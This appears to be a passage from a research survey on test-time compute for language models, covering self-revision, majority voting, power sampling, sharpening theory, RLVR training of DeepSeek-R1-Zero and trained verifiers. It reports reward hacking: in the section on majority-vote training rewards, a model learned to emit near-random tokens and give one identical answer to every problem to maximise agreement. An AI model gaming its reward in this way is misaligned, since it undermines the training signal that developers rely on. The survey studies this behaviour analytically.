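| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 1.18 → 1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 0.99 → 0.89 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 0.95 → 1.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 1.20 → 1.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 → 100 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

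On SAT, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1 per cent of problems for any model. On BBEH and a set of expert-level questions, the figure reached 13.25 per cent. Within BBEH, the average gain was larger for kinds of problem that were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and negligible or negative for some, such as recommending films. Two language models rated how verifiable each kind was, so the correlation is only indicative. In Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, which suggests that it treated the request to reconsider the clue as a request to change it.

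Stav and colleagues' SAT results show that a second pass helps. They don't show that it is the best use of the extra tokens, because the study didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as drawing more answers and choosing the most common one.

Zhang's study, published in September 2026, is less favourable. It covers 29 open-weight models, some of them trained for reasoning, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference problems. When Zhang tried five different instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and pressing the model to change its answer lowered it more.

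Large gains mostly occurred where many first answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 17.4 per cent on GSM8K and gained 25.5 points, even though revision made 19 per cent of its right answers wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained for reasoning, already had 1,220 of 1,319 answers right. Revision corrected 27 of its 99 wrong answers (27 per cent) but made 31 of the right ones wrong (2.5 per cent), a net loss of four. This run limited the reasoning to 1,024 tokens and cut off about half of the first attempts, so it is weak evidence about models that can finish their reasoning. Such models may also have learned in training to check their work before they answer, which leaves less for a separate revision to correct.

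Since revision helps on some questions and harms on others, Zhang also trained programs to predict from the first answer whether to revise it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, and revising selectively did no better. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were kept separate from the training ones. The programs learned from questions with known answers, so even where selective revision works, it relies partly on an answer key.

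## Can a model's own probabilities or agreement between its answers replace a verifier?

A harness can score a model's answers without asking the model to evaluate them, which avoids the failures of self-criticism. It can count how often the same answer appears across many attempts, or multiply the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens as it wrote them. Both scores are intrinsic signals, which Chen and colleagues rank as the weakest kind of signal and the kind that takes the least compute.

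### Majority voting

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write 40 solutions to each problem, then took the most common final answer. They expected this to work because a hard problem often has several correct routes to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

The vote ignores how each solution got to its answer. In effect, it estimates the total probability of all the working *z* that leads to an answer *a*:

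$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z, a \mid x)$$

With enough votes, the harness returns whichever answer has the largest total, right or wrong.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40 per cent, its closest rival has 25 per cent, and the rest is spread over many other answers. A vote among 40 attempts is right about 88 per cent of the time and a vote among 100 about 97 per cent, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts grows. If the right answer instead has a probability of 30 per cent and one wrong answer has 45 per cent, a vote is right about 13 per cent of the time with 40 attempts and 4 per cent with 100, and the figure approaches zero. Voting then does worse than a single attempt, but an oracle that recognises right answers would succeed 97 per cent of the time with only ten attempts.

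As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting levels off at the share of benchmark questions for which the model's most probable answer is right. This fits Brown and colleagues' result that voting hardly improved between 100 and 10,000 attempts.

Voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding to 74.4 per cent. The gain on a commonsense quiz was smaller, from 79.0 to 80.7 per cent. The much weaker UL2-20B improved from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent on GSM8K, but scored zero with or without voting when asked to join the last letters of four words.

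Voting needs no labelled answers or extra training, but people still supplied some guidance. They wrote the eight worked solutions in the arithmetic prompts and the rule that picked out the number after "The answer is". Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Two good essays will almost never match word for word. Two correct programs can also look quite different, so CodeT runs programs and groups them by the tests they pass.

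Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole solution. When they averaged the probability over the solution's length, PaLM scored 74.1 per cent on GSM8K, about the same as with a plain vote, because it gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. When they used the raw probability, which shrinks with every extra token, accuracy fell to 59.9 per cent. On this evidence, the model's probabilities added no useful information to the agreement between its answers.

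### Sampling whole texts by their likelihood

Later work has found more use for likelihood. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) use a method they call power sampling. They try to draw texts in proportion to *p*(*x*)^α, where *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for the text *x* and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

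It resembles low-temperature sampling, a common setting that raises the probability of each next token to a power and rescales. But low temperature sharpens each choice separately, without regard to what can follow it. Karan and Du illustrate the difference with two-token texts made from the letters a and b. In a version of their example whose probabilities sum to one, the model gives "ab" 0.44, "ba" 0.28, "bb" 0.28 and "aa" zero. With α = 2, the weights for the first letter are:

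| First letter | Power sampling | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| b | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 |

Power sampling starts with "a" 55 per cent of the time, while low-temperature sampling starts with "b" 62 per cent of the time. Starting with "b" is more likely in total, but that probability is split between two texts that are each less likely than "ab".

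With the same split, likelihood and agreement can favor different answers. If the first letter were the answer to a question, b would win a majority vote by 56 to 44, even though the most likely single text begins with a. Agreement does better when right answers tend to come with many different solutions, and likelihood does better when they tend to come with one very probable solution.

Drawing from *p*^α directly would require adding up the powers for every possible text, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that only needs to compare two texts at a time:

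1. Have the model extend the text by a block of 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and have the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the rewrite with the probability given below, and otherwise keep the old version.
4. After ten attempted rewrites, move on to the next block.

$$A = \min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

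Here *x* is the current text, *x*′ is the rewrite, and the *q* terms correct for how likely the model is to propose each from the other. Without that correction, the program would accept any rewrite that was more likely than the current text, and with α = 4 it would accept a rewrite half as likely about one time in 16. Accepting some less likely rewrites helps it avoid getting stuck. If the program ran long enough, its texts would follow *p*^α exactly. With ten rewrites per block, an answer of average length uses about nine times as many tokens as usual.

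Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was also compared with. The GRPO model was trained on MATH problems with known answers, whereas HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science.

| Model | Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
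| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

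For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. That is impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, but much of the gain comes from low temperature alone, which needs no extra computation and accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. The GRPO models were also trained only on mathematics, so HumanEval and GPQA tested them outside their training. GRPO made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming, so beating it there is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The tests are also small enough that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's one-point deficit on GPQA amounts to two questions out of 198.

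Karan and Du also tested power sampling on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no answer key because its prompts ask for things like film reviews and help with emails. A GPT-4 judge preferred Qwen2.5-7B's responses to a reference model's 7.1 per cent of the time with ordinary sampling, 7.6 per cent after GRPO and 8.6 per cent with power sampling. The differences are small, but a method that needs no verifier is most useful on tasks like these, where nobody can write one.

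### Faster samplers

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show exactly how power sampling differs from low temperature. The weight for a next token is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for the futures it leads to:

$$p_{\text{power}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{\alpha} \sum_{\text{futures}} p(\text{future} \mid x_{<t}, x_t)^{\alpha}$$

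In the two-letter example, the letter a has one possible future, with probability 1, so its factor is 1. The letter b has two futures with probability 0.5 each, so its factor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. This halves b's weight from 0.314 to 0.157, which matches the table. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor by having the model draft a few continuations of each promising token. They report that this method produces answers more than ten times faster than repeated rewriting.

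In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) direct the rewrites to places where the model was uncertain about the next token, because rewriting a passage of near-certain tokens mostly reproduces it. This was up to 12.6 times faster and about as accurate, or slightly more so. However, their headline scores use the best of four uncertainty thresholds for each benchmark, and finding the best one requires an answer key. In eight repeated runs with thresholds in the lower part of the range, the gain remained on MATH500, but there was no clear difference on HumanEval or GPQA.

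*The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes another variant, which extends several partial texts in parallel and favours those whose continuations look most probable. The title reflects an idea behind much of this research, that the model already gives correct solutions a fair amount of probability and they only need to be found. But searching by likelihood also requires correct solutions to be more probable than wrong ones.

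### Do the samplers reach their target?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (October 2026) that the samplers work for a simpler reason than the theory gives. They ran Karan and Du's method for 400 rewrites and found that, as α rose, it behaved increasingly like a hill-climber, which accepts a rewrite only if it is more likely than the current text and then gets stuck.

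They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a faster method that generates many texts in parallel and periodically replaces the low-weight ones with copies of the others. In one run with 64 texts, the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 texts descended from just six distinct openings.

If the samplers mostly just keep likely texts, then keeping likely texts should do about as well without the statistics. The researchers tested two ways of doing this. One was best-of-N with the average log-probability per token as the score. The other wrote 16 texts at once and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. They also built a sampler that should come much closer to *p*^α, by fine-tuning the model to match it. These are the accuracies on MATH500 with α = 4:

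| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N by average likelihood | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keep the likeliest every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned to match *p*^α | Collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Repeatedly keeping the most likely texts achieved most of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. It gave 6.9 of the 7.5 points for the first model, the full gain for the second and 3.9 of the 4.9 points for the third. Sampling closer to the target distribution helped only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also improved on GPQA, from 35.1 per cent with low temperature to 41.0 per cent. Phi-3.5-mini did worse with this closer sampling than with Power-SMC.

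The table shows that the original Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning drove it towards very short answers because each extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one. If each token has probability 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. The most likely text may therefore be one that skips the working. The other samplers avoided this only because they never got close to *p*^α. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may resist the collapse because their training gave them a stronger prior over answer length.

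I don't think the critique shows that plain best-of-N is always enough.

Guo and colleagues compiled published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, in which best-of-32 scored 68.4 per cent, compared with 74.8 for power sampling and 69.0 for low temperature. These figures come from different papers with different settings, but they fit the table above, where selecting among unfinished texts beat selecting among finished ones for two of the three models. In their comparison, Talwar and colleagues report only the diagnostics for Karan and Du's own sampler, not its accuracy scores.

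Likelihood can also be a poor guide on harder material. On GPQA, keeping the most likely texts every 64 tokens did worse than sampling at low temperature for all three models.

### The theory of sharpening

All these methods move probability towards outputs that the model already rates as likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and analyse when it can work. They start by asking how a model can improve by learning only from its own outputs, which can't give it information that it didn't already have.

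They answer that the model may hold useful information that takes a lot of computation to extract. Computing the probability of a given text is easy, but finding the most probable text can be extremely hard, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. Extra computation can help by searching, much as it can help someone find a name in a phone book sorted by number.

In the simplest version of the theory, the score is the log-probability of the whole response, and the goal is the highest-scoring response, *y*\*(*x*). A model counts as sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of prompts, it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to that response. In practice, more than half is enough, because greedy decoding must then find the response, since no other token can be more probable at any step. Below one half, greedy decoding can fail. In the two-letter example, "ab" is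 the most likely text, with probability 0.44, but greedy decoding starts with b.

The cost depends on how often the model already produces its likeliest response, which the theory measures with a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

*C* is the average, over prompts, of the expected number of attempts needed to draw the most likely response once. A few prompts where even the most likely response has a low probability can dominate this average. If the most likely response has probability 0.1 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, *C* is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to *C*. Training by reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this limit, but only under further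 assumptions about the model.

Coverage here concerns the model's likeliest response, which may not be correct, whereas pass@k counts only correct responses. The theory assumes that the likeliest response is a good one, and the proofs establish only that a method will find it. If that response is wrong, a method that meets all the theory's conditions will return the wrong answer more reliably.

Huang and colleagues tested this assumption with seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most likely of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, correct responses were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues saw a different result with PaLM in 2022, but they used different models, tasks and scoring.

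In theory, reinforcement learning can also produce the distribution that power sampling draws from. Suppose training rewards a model with the log-probability that its original version gives to each response, and a penalty of strength β keeps it close to that version. The optimal model's probabilities are then proportional to the original probabilities *p* raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1/3, this matches power sampling with α = 4. A developer can therefore do the sharpening once, in training, instead of repeating it for every question.

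### Majority votes as training rewards

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model using agreement between its answers as the reward, without supplying the correct answers. At each training step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems. The program treated the most common answer to each problem as correct, gave a reward of 1 to every response that matched it and 0 to the rest, and updated the model's weights.

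The researchers trained the model on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. At its best, it was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the training sets, MATH and past AIME contests, its peak accuracy matched that of training with correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy from training with correct answers kept rising gradually. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to the same collapse.

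The reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the model had learned an easier way to make its answers agree. After the collapse, it wrote a string of nearly random tokens and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem. When all its answers to a problem match, the model earns the highest possible reward. This is reward hacking, and more training on the same reward would not correct it.

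Voting does less harm when it only selects an answer than when the model is also trained on the result. In the earlier example, where the right answer has 30 per cent and a wrong one has 45 per cent, a vote returns the wrong answer but does not change the model. Training on that vote rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one, so the model's later attempts may no longer include the right answer.

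Shafayat and colleagues point out that stopping early avoids the collapse, and that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to tell when to stop. But those answers are outside guidance, and they are needed at the point where the model's own signal fails.

The procedure can also run on the test questions, since it needs no answers. Zuo and others developed this idea at about the same time, calling it test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Like Test-Time Self-Play, it changes the model's weights. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on unlabelled test questions in this way, majority voting on those questions became more accurate. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately couldn't do that, because the most common answer would stay the most common. The model probably learned something from the questions where the vote was right that changed its answers to other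 questions.

### Confidence and random rewards

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dispenses with the vote and rewards the model for its own confidence. Talwar and colleagues report that it matched training with correct answers on the kind of problem it trained on. A common measure of confidence, which Karan and Du also use, looks at how concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token:

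$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and *T* is the number of tokens. If the model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that token scores −0.33. If it gives each option 0.5, the token scores −0.69. Training on such a reward can improve accuracy if the model is more confident when it is right. But the formula doesn't use the correct answer, so a model that became certain of everything would get the highest score even if its answers were wrong.

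Talwar and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao and others, for improvements in mathematical reasoning from rewards with a weak or even negative correlation with correctness. Karan and Du cite it for training on random rewards. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from something else, possibly the training algorithm. Talwar and colleagues also cite a finding that GRPO tends to push extra probability towards outputs that the model already ranks highly. If so, even a random reward could sharpen the model.

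The main objection is that gains like these may depend on the model family. A random reward can only bring out what a model already does fairly well, and some models may have much more ability to bring out than others. Gains can differ widely even when the rewards are correct. In Karan and Du's results, training on MATH raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 78.5 per cent on MATH500, but Phi-3.5-mini only from 40.0 to 40.6. Shafayat and colleagues ran all their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so their early gains may not carry over to other families either.

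Random rewards would be a useful control in such studies. If a model improves by 20 points with majority-vote rewards and by 15 with random ones, the votes account for only about five points of the gain.

### Where likelihood and correctness come to agree

Extra computation can improve a fixed model's answers without a verifier at run time, as long as the model already tends to give right answers more probability than wrong ones. This must be true of the final answer for voting to work, and of the whole text for likelihood-based selection. The evidence that models meet this condition is strongest in school and competition mathematics and weaker in graduate-level science. Sampling more answers cannot show whether a model meets it on a particular question, because a confident mistake and a confident right answer produce the same votes and probabilities.

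People also use answer keys to tune these methods. Karan and Du chose α = 4 because it worked best on reasoning tasks, although accuracy varied little across values above 2.

The model produces this signal itself at run time, but the signal's usefulness comes mainly from training on outside sources. A model gives "56" a higher probability than "54" after "What is 7 × 8?" because of its training, and much of the text it trained on came from people who knew their multiplication tables. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had specialised training in mathematics before anyone tried cleverer ways of sampling from it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had training on instructions before closer sharpening helped it. It is still unclear how much of the agreement between likelihood and correctness comes from imitating human text, and how much from later training in which a checker rewarded right answers.

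## When a trained reasoning model checks itself, where did it learn to?

Many recent models recheck their work before they answer, without being prompted to. One source of the habit is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the model's answers determines how training changes its weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, is a fairly clean example because DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, without the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions first.

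### One training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Each step of the training works like this:

1. The program takes 32 questions and puts each into a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer after it.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, which makes 512 attempts.
3. A rule compares each final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, test cases do this job. The model also earns a reward for keeping to the format.
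4. The program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question.
5. An update to the weights makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step gives each attempt a number called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. To keep updates small, the method caps how far one update can move a probability and penalizes the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself. This method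 is GRPO, which GEPA and power sampling were compared with earlier.

The rule scores only the final answer, so it doesn't reward long working for its own sake. But if attempts that recheck a line of algebra are right more often than attempts that don't, they will have a higher advantage on average, and rechecking will become more common without the rule having to identify which line the recheck fixed.

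### What the training changed

Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded attempts, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Majority voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. On the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 per cent.

The model's responses also grew steadily longer, and it came to spend hundreds or thousands of tokens exploring and revising a solution. Part of this growth depended on a limit that people set. At training step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

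DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest rechecking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer texts contain more of most words, so this increase alone doesn't show that the model rechecked more often per line. The change in how often the model wrote "wait" is more telling, since it hardly used the word early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. The model learned to write this word itself, whereas in budget forcing the surrounding program inserts it.

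The 77.9 per cent is the average accuracy of single attempts. DeepSeek needed the answer key to mark the test, but nothing used the key to choose among the attempts or told the model that it had made a mistake. Training, by contrast, needed the rule to determine how to change the model. The rule also limited what DeepSeek could train on. All 26,000 mathematics questions had answers that a program could match, and DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

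The model checks itself at run time without outside help, but it learned to do so from outside sources, and the answer key was only one of them. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretrained model had already seen a great deal of written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. This meant it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. DeepSeek taught the next model, DeepSeek-R1, more directly. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results before DeepSeek trained R1 on them. DeepSeek warns that the vivid patterns in R1's reasoning "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", so a phrase like "Hmm, let me check that" is weak evidence of what the rewards alone would have produced.

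### Is grading better than copying?

The s1 model learned to reason at length by copying another model's solutions, without rewards. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that this approach falls further behind methods that use verification or reinforcement learning as the reasoning gets longer.

The paper compares two ways of training a model with *n* examples and a limit of *H* tokens per answer. In the verifier-free method, the model learns to copy correct solutions from an expert. In the verifier-based method, the examples are the model's own attempts, each with a score. A verifier first learns to predict these scores, and then the model learns to produce answers that the verifier scores highly.

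The score depends on speed as well as correctness. An attempt earns one point for each token left when it reaches the correct solution, so reaching it at token 300 of 1,000 earns about 700 points.

The argument makes two assumptions about the starting model. Its solutions to the same problem must vary widely in efficiency, which the paper calls heterogeneity. It must also have a reasonable chance of beating its own average score by a clear margin, which the paper calls anti-concentration. Setlur and colleagues then prove bounds on how far each method falls short of the best expert that isn't too different from the starting model:

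$$\text{copying: at least about } \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{verification: at most about } \frac{H}{n}$$

With a limit of 10,000 tokens and 10,000 examples, copying falls short by 100 points and verification by 1, ignoring constants. If both numbers rise to 40,000, copying falls short by 200 and verification still by 1. The bound for copying is a worst case, so it doesn't apply to every model and every expert. The intuition is that expert solutions include detours, and a model that copies them can't learn which detours were worth taking, while scores provide that information.

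Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. For copying, they trained the model on a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one, so that it would learn to revise until it succeeded. For verification, they used best-of-N with a verifier trained on right and wrong attempts. Best-of-N was about eight times as efficient as copying in its use of inference computation and six times as efficient in its use of data. It also beat s1 with budget forcing with the same amount of computation.

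These results favour verification, but the MATH experiment used best-of-N, not reinforcement learning. Best-of-N needs its verifier at run time, whereas R1-Zero works without one. The researchers did use reinforcement learning on an artificial task, in which a small model, GPT-2 XL, had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. There, reinforcement learning beat copying by a growing margin as the token limit and the amount of data increased together. But copying did better in both experiments when the solutions varied little. Copying also depends on checking, because the copied solutions have to be correct, and in these experiments an automatic check selected them.

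The second assumption also weakens on hard problems, because a grader can reward only what the model sometimes does already. On MATH, about a quarter of the *correct* attempts beat the average by the required margin. If the model solves a problem one time in a hundred, only about one attempt in 400 will beat the average by that margin, and the guarantee becomes 100 times weaker than for a problem the model always solves.

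### New abilities or better odds?

That raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the answer in coverage with many attempts. An invented example with two problems shows why this is informative:

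| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average coverage with 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but it has lost a problem that the original could solve with patience.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to versions of the same models trained with RLVR. On every mathematics benchmark, the trained version solved more problems with one attempt, but the original overtook it when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than the trained version with 128 attempts. As training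 went on, accuracy with one attempt rose while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

With that many attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers also checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the original model, and concluded that the original could already produce them. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve.

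GRPO's group comparison may be one reason for the loss of coverage. If a model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, there is about a 72 per cent chance that all 16 attempts will fail, in which case the problem has no influence on the update. Updates for easier problems keep changing the same weights.

One reply is that going from 10 to 80 per cent on problem A is a real improvement even if training adds nothing new, because rare right answers are of little use without an oracle to identify them. Another is that, with enough attempts, coverage would count solutions too rare to matter. Yue and colleagues point out, however, that the original models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

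Another reply is that the models in the study may have trained too briefly and on too narrow a range of problems. Most of the mathematics models had trained only on GSM8K and MATH, and one of the programming models had trained for 832 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 10,000 steps and began using "wait" heavily only in the last quarter of the run, so short runs may miss behaviour that longer ones would bring out. But a model can pick up a new habit without becoming able to solve new problems, and higher accuracy with one attempt doesn't show whether it can. Yue and colleagues limit their claim to current methods and suggest that longer training and interaction over several turns might take RLVR further.

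Setlur and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that as the token limit grows, models trained with verifiers must eventually solve new questions as well as answer old ones faster. But they measure success against experts that stay fairly close to the starting model, so the starting model may already have been able to solve these questions occasionally. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues still consider it possible that RLVR only shifts probability among solutions the starting model could already produce. I find Yue and colleagues' account the more convincing for standard training on standard problem sets, but it is weaker evidence about much longer training.

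### Teaching a model to criticise

Rewarding a model for correct final answers doesn't directly teach it to explain what is wrong with an attempt. Rewarding a separate verifier for rejecting wrong solutions doesn't teach this either, because the verifier can reject a wrong solution for a flaw that doesn't exist and still receive the full reward.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek described in November 2025, deals with this by adding a second checker called a meta-verifier. According to *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), the meta-verifier grades the verifier's criticisms, and its grades form part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier learned from people's assessments of the quality of criticisms, and could then grade new ones in their place. The verifier's standard for a good criticism therefore comes from people, even though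 none of them reads its criticisms during use.

Wu and Raghunathan's own method, self-trained verification, does without the human assessments but uses reference solutions instead. It relies on the fact that finding a mistake is easier with a correct solution to compare against. The same model plays two parts. As the teacher, it sees the problem, an attempt and the reference solution. As the student, it sees only the problem and the attempt. Training moves the student's verdicts and comments towards the teacher's:

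$$\mathcal{L} = D\big(V_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y, y^*)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}}$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* the attempt and *y*\* the reference solution. *D* measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the last term penalises wrong verdicts. In use, the verifier has no reference solution. It either accepts an attempt or rejects it with comments. After a rejection, the answering model revises its attempt, and this repeats for up to 20 rounds.

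Wu and Raghunathan tried this with Qwen3-8B as both the answering model and the verifier. They used mathematics problems, and science questions from the SciKnowEval benchmark, that the model seldom or never solved in 32 trial attempts. These are the results on the science questions:

| Method | Never solved in trials (%) | Solved less than 20% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 1.5 | 11.5 |
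| Qwen3-8B with untrained self-checking | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 8.0 | 23.6 |

Untrained self-checking made almost no difference, as in many of the self-correction experiments. With the trained verifier, the small model beat one about 30 times its size, but the comparison didn't hold compute equal, because the large models didn't get 20 rounds of revision. The gains were smaller on mathematics. Qwen3-32B alone solved 2.7 per cent of the never-solved problems and 17.8 per cent of the others, and the trained verifier raised these figures to 5.5 and 27.4 per cent.

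Some alternatives did much worse. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and fine-tuning it on text written by the teacher didn't help. A version of DeepSeek's meta-verifier approach also had little effect, but this was a weak test because Wu and Raghunathan had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's own meta-verifier.

The comments mattered as well as the verdicts. When the researchers replaced every verdict with a correct one, accuracy on the easier mathematics problems was 5.2 percentage points higher with the untrained verifier's comments than with only a statement that the answer seemed wrong. The trained verifier's comments raised it by another 3.2 points. Accurate criticism had also helped in Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld test.

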